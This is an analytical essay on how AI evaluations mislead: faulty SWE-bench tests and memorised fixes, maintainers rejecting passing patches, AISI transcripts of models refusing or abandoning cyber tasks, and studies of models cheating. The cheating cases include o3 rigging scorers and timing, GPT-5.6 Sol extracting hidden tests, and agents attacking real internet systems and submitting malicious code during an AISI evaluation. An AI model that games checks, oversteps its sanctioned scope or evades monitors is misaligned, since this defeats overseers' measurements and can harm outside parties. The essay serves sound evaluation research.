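OpenAI chose the problems, ran the reviews and reported the totals for both audits, and it competes on the benchmarks it was judging. Neither post reports a check by an outside team. OpenAI also published little evidence that would let readers trace the totals to specific tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026) set out to remove only Pro tasks with published task-level evidence of a fault. Of the 113 tasks it removed, it credited 112 to a separate public audit and one to OpenAI's.

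Two later studies come closer to a check. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, gave two language models the instructions and tests for every task in both benchmarks and asked whether any reasonable, correct fix would fail. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Many of those known cases came from labels OpenAI's annotators produced for Verified, so the study isn't wholly independent of OpenAI. Dan and colleagues, at Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company behind Pro, had engineers repair tasks by hand. A second engineer had to solve each reworded task from its text alone before it went back into the benchmark.

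| Check | Benchmark | Tasks examined | Found faulty | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | about 82 | 16% |
| OpenAI, July, agents and a researcher | Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, July, engineers | Pro | the same 286 | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | all 500 | 117 | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | all 731 | 258 | 35% |
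| Dan and colleagues | Pro | all 731 | 480 | 66% |

The last row covers more kinds of problem than the others. For 228 of its 480 tasks, the main repair was to the grading scripts or the test environment. Dan and colleagues attribute the problems in 141 tasks, or 19%, to tests that require something the instructions don't state. The estimates for strict tests therefore differ considerably, but none is small.

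Aggarwal and Hu also tested their verdicts by running code. They had a language model loosen the disputed requirements in the tests for flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches from leading entries that had failed only the tests for the requested fix. Of these, 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so for comparison they also had tests loosened on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, the top 30 entries would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. That is an upper limit, since a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the changes relied partly on that model's own verdicts.

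A model can fail a Pro task over a small detail that the instructions leave out. One task is to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the hidden test includes an application whose name the program can't read. The historical fix uses the name of the application's folder instead and removes the ending, which gives "Sample". Models returned "Sample.app", and none of the setups that Dan and colleagues tried passed. After they added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems they tested passed.

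### Passing a test that asks for an unstated detail

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its February audit the company took this as a sign of training contamination. The tests for these tasks require a detail that the issue doesn't give. A model that has only the issue and the old code can't be expected to know that detail, so a model that supplies it probably learned it somewhere else.

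How much a pass proves depends on how guessable the detail is. If E means that the model met the fix in training, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } E \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid E)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } E)}$$

Suppose a model that has seen the fix passes 80% of the time. If a model that hasn't seen it would guess the required detail 5% of the time, one pass multiplies the odds that the model has seen the fix by 16. If the detail is a name that a model would choose half the time without seeing the fix, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.6, which is hardly worth reporting.

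A model can supply an unstated detail without having seen the fix. The existing code may suggest it. For example, the pylint test that imports `get_annotation` also imports `get_visibility`, and if `get_visibility` was already in the project, `get_annotation` would be a natural name for a related new function. Models also follow conventions, as programmers do. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks whose tests require a particular arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message, yet nearly all the leading entries passed them with patches that differed from one another. A model may also guess correctly, particularly over many attempts. Or the reviewers may have been wrong to think the task nearly impossible.

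Luck is unlikely to explain all 31. If they all came from the roughly 82 faulty problems, a model without prior exposure would have had to get past the obstacle 38% of the time. It could have done so in some cases by inferring what was needed from the surrounding code, though, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of these tasks an unexposed model would solve.

The best evidence is a passage in GPT-5.2's visible reasoning. One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The model wrote that this parameter might have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later versions of Django. It evidently had information about later versions of the code it was editing, but this could have come from Django's public release notes rather than from SWE-bench. The distinction matters for accusing a company of training on the test, but not for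 interpreting the score, because neither source would help with a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

OpenAI also looked for memorized fixes more directly. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix down to the line numbers. GPT-5 was given the fixes before it asked its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The post gives examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized.

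This establishes exposure, but not how much of any score depends on it. A model that can recite a fix on request may still work out the repair for itself. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure goes further than the figures it published. To support it, someone would have to compare a model's results on tasks whose fixes it can recite with its results on equally hard tasks whose fixes it can't. Aggarwal and Hu propose a related experiment that would compare how well models released at different times supply the unstated details, first from the issue alone and then with the old code available.

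The evidence of memorization is weaker on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, including 18 that no setup they tried had solved. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Models that remembered the fixes should have solved some of the 18 before the repair. However, the team found some of its faulty tasks by examining failed runs, so its sample favors tasks that models don't remember.

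Still, models must have passed some unfair tests on Pro. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. If its engineers' assessments are right, only about 551 tasks were either sound or flawed mainly because their tests checked too little. At least 36 passes must then have come on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Guesswork, memory and fixes copied from GitHub could all have contributed.

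### What maintainers made of patches that passed

Even a fair test covers only part of what a software project's maintainers want from a patch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automatic grading with human review.

The first comparison, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), graded patches the way SWE-bench does, but on different tasks. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

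Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of these got the core function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. The time estimates are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original fixes. METR had also thrown out several runs in which the agent found the human fix on GitHub, which is how fixes leaked on SWE-bench Pro.

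For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the historical fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of that 68%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50. Even on this scale, the automatic grader's scores averaged 24 points higher than the maintainers'. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests wouldn't have been merged.

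The maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, but they rejected others because the patch broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The results hardly changed when METR instead counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR also converted the scores into 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model completes such tasks half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Most Verified tasks take people similar amounts of time, so both figures involve some extrapolation, and METR trusts the size of the difference more than either number.

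The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in some ways and helped them in others. They had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and revise their work. METR says that better prompting might remove many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. But it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some old fixes.

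METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one issue. The audits found many good patches among the failures, but the results may not conflict, because METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random and the two kinds of study apply different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test rejects working code, while a maintainer can refuse a patch even if the code works.

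The study provides little evidence about progress since then. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay reanalysing METR's data, treats the merge rates as evidence that models' programming ability hadn't improved for more than a year. METR calls the evidence on trends weak because the result depends on which models are included. The essay acknowledges that nobody has measured merge rates as carefully for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

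### Threat models that need software to work without supervision

Some routes to harm depend on a model writing working programs that nobody checks. An attacker without programming skills might ask for a tool and run whatever the model returns. A company might also let agents extend its research software for months while no one reads most of the changes.

The maintainers' standard is too high for the attacker, who doesn't care about documentation or style and may need the tool to work only once. In that case, the only rejections that matter are those of code that didn't do what it was meant to. For the company's research software, the maintainers' standard is much closer to what the threat model requires. Each careless patch becomes part of the code that the next agent has to understand, and METR expects qualities such as documentation and test coverage to matter more as projects grow.

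How to interpret a SWE-bench result depends on whether a skilled human supervises the model. A competent programmer who spends 26 minutes repairing a nearly finished patch has saved time, so if the threat model includes such a person, passing the tests may be the better measure. Without one, nobody repairs the patch. Real settings also lack hidden tests, so the model has to notice its own mistakes, an ability SWE-bench doesn't measure separately.

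Tests that are too strict can instead make a model look less capable than it is. Someone who wants a working program will usually accept any version that works, so a model that fails only because it chose another name for a function has the ability that the threat model requires. In July 2026 an evaluator could have concluded from the 80.3% score on Pro that the best models still failed one task in five. On the repaired set of 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed four. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the repaired set still uses public code whose fixes are older than the models, so memory may have helped. Even so, faulty tests accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

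A high score on small repairs doesn't show that a model can complete a long project unsupervised either. The historical fixes in METR's Verified sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, and an unsupervised project could need hundreds of such changes. If each change independently had a 95% chance of being right, a series of 20 would all be right only 36% of the time. A model would do better than that if it found and corrected its own mistakes, and worse if its early mistakes misled its later work. Evaluators can test this by giving the model a long project in private code and checking whether the finished program works.

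## What transcripts changed in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber results

On SWE-bench, models often failed because the tests rejected working code. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own cyber tests and found that a model can also fail because it never starts the work. In 2026, AISI searched newer transcripts for cheating.

### Nine models and 71 tasks

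AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, covers nine models that two developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI anonymises the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with the letter identifying the developer and the numbers running from oldest to newest. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level, for a total of 710 attempts per model.

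At each turn, a model could comment on its progress and call one of five tools. Two ran commands and Python code, two helped take compiled programs apart, and the last, "submit", checked whether a proposed flag was right, with no limit on the number of guesses. If the model didn't call a tool, the software sent it a message telling it to continue. An attempt ended when the model submitted the correct flag, ran out of room for more text, or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

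AISI's main measure was the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest models, A4 and B5, each solved 55% of the tasks, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. AISI wanted to know whether the failures reflected a real lack of ability.

### From reading a sample to scanning messages

Staff began by reading failed attempts from ten tasks. B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright or returned a warning that the request violated the developer's usage policy. A1, B2 and B3 made a first attempt, then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summed up their progress and stopped using tools. Some of the other problems looked more like limits of ability. For example, A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 got stuck repeating itself.

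A small sample couldn't show how common these problems were, so AISI counted the messages in each transcript. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800, and those with fewer than 100 were mostly successes. None was short enough to suggest a lucky guess or a broken scorer. But about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal into the submit tool, as if it were a flag. Guesses were unlimited, so it could do this hundreds of times in one attempt. Over its 710 attempts, B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times.

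One of the checks on tool use would not have revealed this. AISI had told the models to call a tool at every turn, and it measured how often they did. B1, B2 and B3 called one in fewer than 75% of their messages, but B4 did so in close to 100%, presumably because each apology was itself a tool call. B4 stood out only when AISI counted the calls to each tool separately.

Message length helped to identify the models that gave up gradually. The median comment from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, long comments became more common as an attempt went on and coincided with gaps in tool use. In one, A1 wrote that it had failed because it had no access to the program it was supposed to study. A reader would have to check the test environment to verify this. AISI also noticed that A3 and A4 hardly used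 their reasoning mode, even though reasoning was set to "high", so they may not have performed at their best.

Keyword searches then found a stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's.

Last, AISI used a scanner built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check individual messages for a given statement or an equivalent, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. AISI had first tried scanning whole transcripts, but checking one message at a time produced more reliable answers. On the ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 made such claims, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages.

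The scanner found almost no problems in B5, even though the keyword search had found many refusals and warnings. The two methods covered different material. The scans included only a small selection of attempts and left out the models' reasoning, and more than three-quarters of B5's comments were empty. This discrepancy supports AISI's recommendation to check results by several methods.

AISI only spot-checked the scanner, and it lists this and the partial coverage among the study's weaknesses. Asking one question about 90 failed attempts cost about £30. At that rate, asking it about all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100, and probably less, since successful attempts are shorter.

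### What B4's score could support

AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. These attempts were correctly scored as producing no flag, but they were spurious failures because they gave no information about whether B4 could have found one.

B4's passes are still evidence of ability, so its score is a minimum estimate of that ability. The score is also evidence of how B4 behaves. Someone who gave it the same tasks, with the same wording and software, would have met persistent refusals about 30% of the time. This is relevant to a threat model in which a novice types plain requests into a public product, but much less relevant if the attacker knows how to get around refusals.

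The score can't support the claim that B4 was unable to solve the tasks it failed, or that it was less able than a model that tried every time. It does set limits on what B4 might have achieved. If *s* is the share of attempts that a model passed, *r* the share in which it never engaged, and *c* the share it would have passed had it always engaged, then:

$$s \le c \le s + r$$

Suppose a model passed 20% of its attempts and refused 30%. If it had never refused, it would have passed between 20% and 50%. Dividing the passes by the attempts in which the model engaged gives 29%, but that assumes the refused attempts were no easier or harder than the rest. Their difficulty may well differ, because a model is more likely to refuse a task that looks dangerous.

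The effect on AISI's headline measure depends on how the refusals were distributed across tasks. If B4 refused about three of its ten attempts on every task, it still made about seven real attempts at each. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in seven, so the loss is moderate. If B4 instead refused all ten attempts on 21 of the 71 tasks, those tasks would count as unsolved regardless of its ability. AISI writes as if B4 had left a third of the tasks unattempted, which suggests the second pattern, but the 30% it reports is a share of attempts. On seven of the ten tasks that no model solved, the attempt AISI plotted for B4 contained almost no use of the command line or Python. The other models failed those tasks too, so the refusals there may not have reduced the number of tasks B4 solved.

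AISI concludes that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but that the data don't show whether the models would have solved more tasks without these problems. The same doubt applies to B5. It scored 55%, one of the two best results in the study, despite policy warnings in almost a third of its transcripts, so the real gap between old and new models may have been wider than the scores show. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary for general readers, mentions refusals in 10% of one agent's attempts and policy warnings in 30% of another's, but leaves out B4's refusals, the most serious fault in the study.

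In a safety test, failures deserve at least as much attention as passes, because a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends entirely on its failures. Evaluators looking for cheating have good reason to focus on passes, since only a pass can inflate a score, but reading only the passes would never have revealed B4's apologies.

B4 was an easy case because it kept using the same words. Dubois and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a model scored unexpectedly low on Cybench. In the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed others, because models word refusals differently, especially across generations.

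They therefore built a scanner that sorts transcripts by whether the agent tries in earnest, refuses at times but makes real progress, avoids the task without saying so, or refuses throughout. The scanner has to read the whole transcript, because a model that refuses at first may comply later. Unstated avoidance is the easiest of the four to mistake for inability, since the agent stays busy and never declines.

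To find out what a model would have done if it hadn't refused, evaluators have to rerun the test with different prompts or fewer restrictions. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide to its open-source scanning tool, suggests further attempts to draw out a model's abilities when a scan finds many refusals. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), by mid-2026 it was also running cyber tests with some of the developers' misuse filters switched off, to measure the most a model could do.

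### Searching 475 runs per model for cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules to reach the goal in a way the task wasn't meant to allow.

Applying this definition to a hacking test takes some care, because the commands for breaking into the target machine, which is the task, may look much the same as those for breaking into the machine that runs the test, which is cheating. Common forms of cheating were searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models tried more than one of these in a single run.

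AISI used a language model as a scanner, which it calls a monitor, to read each model's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the resulting cheating rates, based on 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds the number of runs for GPT-5.4, and the other numbers can be calculated from the percentages.

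| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, chance could easily move a rate two or three points up or down, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably too large to be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. That is plausible, but five models from two developers are weak evidence for it.

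AISI revised the scanner several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases it missed, AISI then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but the post doesn't give that estimate. The examples could include only kinds of cheating that someone had already noticed, so the scanner might do well on them and still miss a kind nobody had thought of. AISI therefore describes its rates as lower bounds on attempted cheating.

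Whether they really are lower bounds also depends on the false alarms that remain:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{share of flags that are correct}}{\text{share of cheating runs that get flagged}}$$

If 95% of the flags behind GPT-5.6 Sol's reported 12.6% were correct and the scanner caught 80% of the runs with cheating, the true rate would be 15%. If only 75% of the flags were correct and the scanner caught 90% of those runs, the true rate would be 10.5%. AISI presumably believes its revisions removed most false alarms, but it doesn't publish the share of flags that were correct.

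### Why the rates don't measure inflated scores

An attempt to cheat inflates a model's score only if it produces the flag, the model would otherwise have failed, and the evaluators leave the pass in their results. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% rate of attempted cheating therefore doesn't mean that its score was 12.6 points too high. Many attempts don't produce the flag. In CAISI's review of Cybench, for example, every flag guess was wrong.

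Suppose 20 of the 60 flagged runs had produced the flag by cheating, and the model would have passed eight of those anyway. Leaving in the other 12 would raise the pass rate by 12 in 475, or about 2.5 percentage points. AISI doesn't publish the corresponding figures for its five models, so readers can't use its rates to correct the models' scores.

How much cheating inflates a result also depends on how the suite is scored. With 71 tasks and ten attempts at each, as in the 2025 study, seven cheated passes would be only 1% of a model's attempts. But if each were the model's only pass on a different task, the share of tasks solved at least once would rise by almost ten percentage points. Seventy cheated passes on tasks the model also solved honestly would leave that share unchanged. A rare form of cheating can therefore inflate this share more than a common one, particularly if it works on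 the hardest tasks, where a model has few honest passes.

AISI also found that neither asking models about their behaviour afterwards nor reading their visible reasoning was enough to detect cheating.

### How far manual review protects the published results

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its estimates. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. Given the rates above, this would mean that every cheating attempt in those results either failed or was caught.

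The Next Web repeats the claim but omits the words "to the best of our knowledge". Those words matter because AISI uses "successfully cheated" to mean cheated without being caught, and its records can't include a case that nobody caught. The claim therefore means only that reviewers know of no such case, and AISI warns in the same post that the scanner may miss some.

How reassuring this is depends on how many passing transcripts reviewers read and how often they missed cheating, and the post gives neither number. If they read 100 randomly chosen passes, found no cheating and missed none, the share of cheated passes could still be as high as 3% (at that rate, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in 20). If they missed one case in four, it could be as high as 4%. An error of that size hardly matters for an average over hundreds of passes, but it could matter a great deal for a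 claim that a model has solved its first expert-level task, which may depend on a single transcript. A person can read that transcript from start to finish and compare it with the intended solution.

AISI also worries that shorter release schedules will leave evaluators too little time for manual review. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

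On 28 July, a week after the post appeared, AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a machine used for a cyber evaluation. In 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet without anyone noticing. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

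The behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. This doesn't show that the manual review had failed, since AISI stopped the runs and reviewed all of them afterwards. But AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed, so it apparently doesn't consider its earlier checks conclusive. Its statement about published results is best treated as provisional until it reports the audit's findings.

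Faulty tasks contributed to the worst behaviour in both documents. In the most striking case in the cheating study, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. In the July incident, mistakes in some of the prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, though some agents broke them even when they had the instructions needed for the intended solution.

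On a broken task, a model that follows the rules will therefore fail even if it has the ability being tested, while one that breaks them may pass without demonstrating it. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way, which should reduce both errors before anyone reads the transcripts.

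## AI research tasks: cheating and permitted solutions that do not transfer

AI companies already use AI agents to help build new models. One threat model is that agents take over so much of this research that models improve faster than people can test and secure them. To find out how close models are to this, evaluators give them research tasks, such as making a training program run faster or making a small model better at mathematics. Most of these tasks have a numerical score, which the agent can often compute itself while it works, so it can try many ways of raising the score, including some that involve no research.

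### Cheating on METR's tasks in 2025 and 2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents how OpenAI's o3 exploited the scorers in HCAST, a collection of mainly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program returned the answer that the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing, so it appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed the scorer's comparison so that any answer would match.

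METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and at least 30% of its RE-Bench runs, including one RE-Bench task where it eventually cheated in every run. METR's main explanation is that agents could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the scoring easier to exploit and may have given them the idea of cheating. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different agent software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

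To find these runs, METR looked for implausibly high scores on RE-Bench, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, honest runs often reach the maximum score, so METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs for people to check. It compared the two methods on older RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cheating runs, the search for high scores found one more, and the flagging model found another two. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, the estimated total is about six cheating runs (3 × 4 ÷ 2), one more than the two methods found together. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the real number is higher.

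Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR tried four added instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. A plain instruction worked better on Cybench, where Kouremetis and colleagues found that it cut signs of cheating by more than half. Misunderstanding doesn't explain o3's behaviour, at least in the case METR tested most directly. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

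METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers newer models and longer tasks. It assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents this share as a minimum. The share is calculated only from apparently successful runs on tasks that would take humans longer than a certain time.

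This makes the figure hard to compare with others. The 0.7% for o3 is a share of all runs, and AISI's rates include failed attempts to cheat. A share of successes also depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. If a model passes by cheating in 4 of every 100 runs, whether the tasks are short or long, the share still varies with task length. On short tasks, where it also passes 80 runs honestly, cheating accounts for 4 of 84 passes, or about 5%. On long tasks, where it passes only 21 honestly, cheating accounts for 4 of 25, or 16%, so a pass is over three times as likely to come from cheating.

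METR provides separate evidence that difficulty matters. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which cheating made the main result almost unusable. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

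METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests in one case, and obtained hidden source code that gave the expected answer in another. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
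|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. All three depend on which runs METR identified as cheating, and the estimate changes enormously depending on how METR treats those runs. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so that estimate extrapolates well past nearly all the data.

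The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because each is calculated under one rule and doesn't account for uncertainty about which rule is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original series. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half, so the choice of rule can change the estimate as much as several generations of models would.

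METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and hadn't reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because a model could depart from the trend and cheating could have affected the other benchmarks too. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

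### What each rule assumes

The three rules can give different pass rates for the same runs. Suppose a model passes three of ten runs without cheating, passes four by cheating and fails the other three. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the pass rate is 30% (3 of 10). If they discard the cheating runs, it is 50% (3 of 6). If they count cheating as success, it is 70% (7 of 10).

What the evaluators usually want to know is how often the model would have passed if it had done the work honestly every time. Let *h* be the number of honest passes, *c* the number of cheating runs and *f* the number of honest failures. If *q* is the share of cheating runs that the model would otherwise have passed honestly, its honest pass rate *p* is:

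$$p = \frac{h + qc}{h + c + f}$$

Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to zero, which assumes the model cheated only where it lacked the ability. Counting it as success sets *q* to one, which assumes the model could have done all four tasks without cheating but took an easier route. Discarding the cheating runs sets *q* to *h*/(*h* + *f*), which assumes the model would have passed half of them without cheating, the same share as it passed of the other runs.

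The right value of *q* differs between tests. Claude Opus 4.8 often looked for the answers on Cybench but did just as well when told not to, so *q* was probably close to one there. For a model that cheats only after its honest attempts have failed, *q* would be close to zero.

Discarding runs where the model cheated biases the result if cheating depends on difficulty. Suppose that five of the ten runs were on short tasks and five on long ones. On the short tasks, the model passed three runs without cheating and failed two. On the long tasks, it cheated in four runs and failed one. Discarding the cheating runs leaves five runs on short tasks and one on a long task, so the resulting 50% pass rate mainly describes the short tasks. If the model couldn't have done any of the long tasks without cheating, the correct figure is 30%.

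Discarding cheating runs can also create the opposite bias, making a model look weaker than it is, if it cheats mostly on easy tasks that it could have passed honestly. It might do this because the scorers for easy tasks are simpler to fool or because it has learned to take the quickest route. Evaluators can reduce either bias by calculating separate pass rates for short and long tasks, but in the example the rate for long tasks would then rest on a single run. Some bias may also remain within each task, because the model may cheat in exactly those runs where its honest approach isn't working.

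If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was failing to solve tasks honestly, 71 hours is too high and the true value is closer to 11.3 hours. METR's general finding about hard tasks makes this plausible but doesn't establish it for this model.

The best rule for scoring cheating also depends on the capability claim. A company that wants to know how much usable research an agent would produce can reasonably count cheating as failure, because a faked result is worthless to it. If the claim is that a model *can't* automate research, the same rule errs toward supporting that claim, because it gives the lowest of the three estimates. If the threat model is an agent that escapes its operators' control, cheating runs are also evidence of relevant ability, because getting around a scorer probably takes similar skills to getting around other restrictions.

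The gap between the highest and lowest estimates equals the share of runs in which the model passed by cheating, which is 40 points in the example, so the choice of rule hardly matters for a model that seldom cheats. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that cheating rates among current models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in tests by the security company Gray Swan. Those tests covered 25 scenarios, and models may cheat more or less often on research tasks. METR also warns that if future models show far less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

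### Closing the loophole and running the task again

Evaluators can measure *q* instead of assuming it by closing the loophole and giving the model the task again. In the ten-run example, they could repair the four tasks on which the model cheated and run each five more times. If the model passed 5 of the 20 new attempts without cheating, *q* would be 25% and the estimated pass rate 40%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error from the reruns would be about 4 percentage points, compared with the 40-point range between the estimates from the three rules.

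A repair can also change how hard the task is. Hiding the scoring program on a RE-Bench task would remove an opportunity to cheat, but also feedback that an honest agent can use to improve its work. An agent that then fails might have succeeded on the original task without cheating. To check for this, evaluators could test a model that doesn't cheat, using both versions of the task. If its results stay about the same, the repair probably hasn't made the task harder.

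Someone still has to read the new transcripts, because the model may find another loophole. Long tasks, for which METR had too little data on GPT-5.6 Sol, are also the most expensive to repair and repeat.

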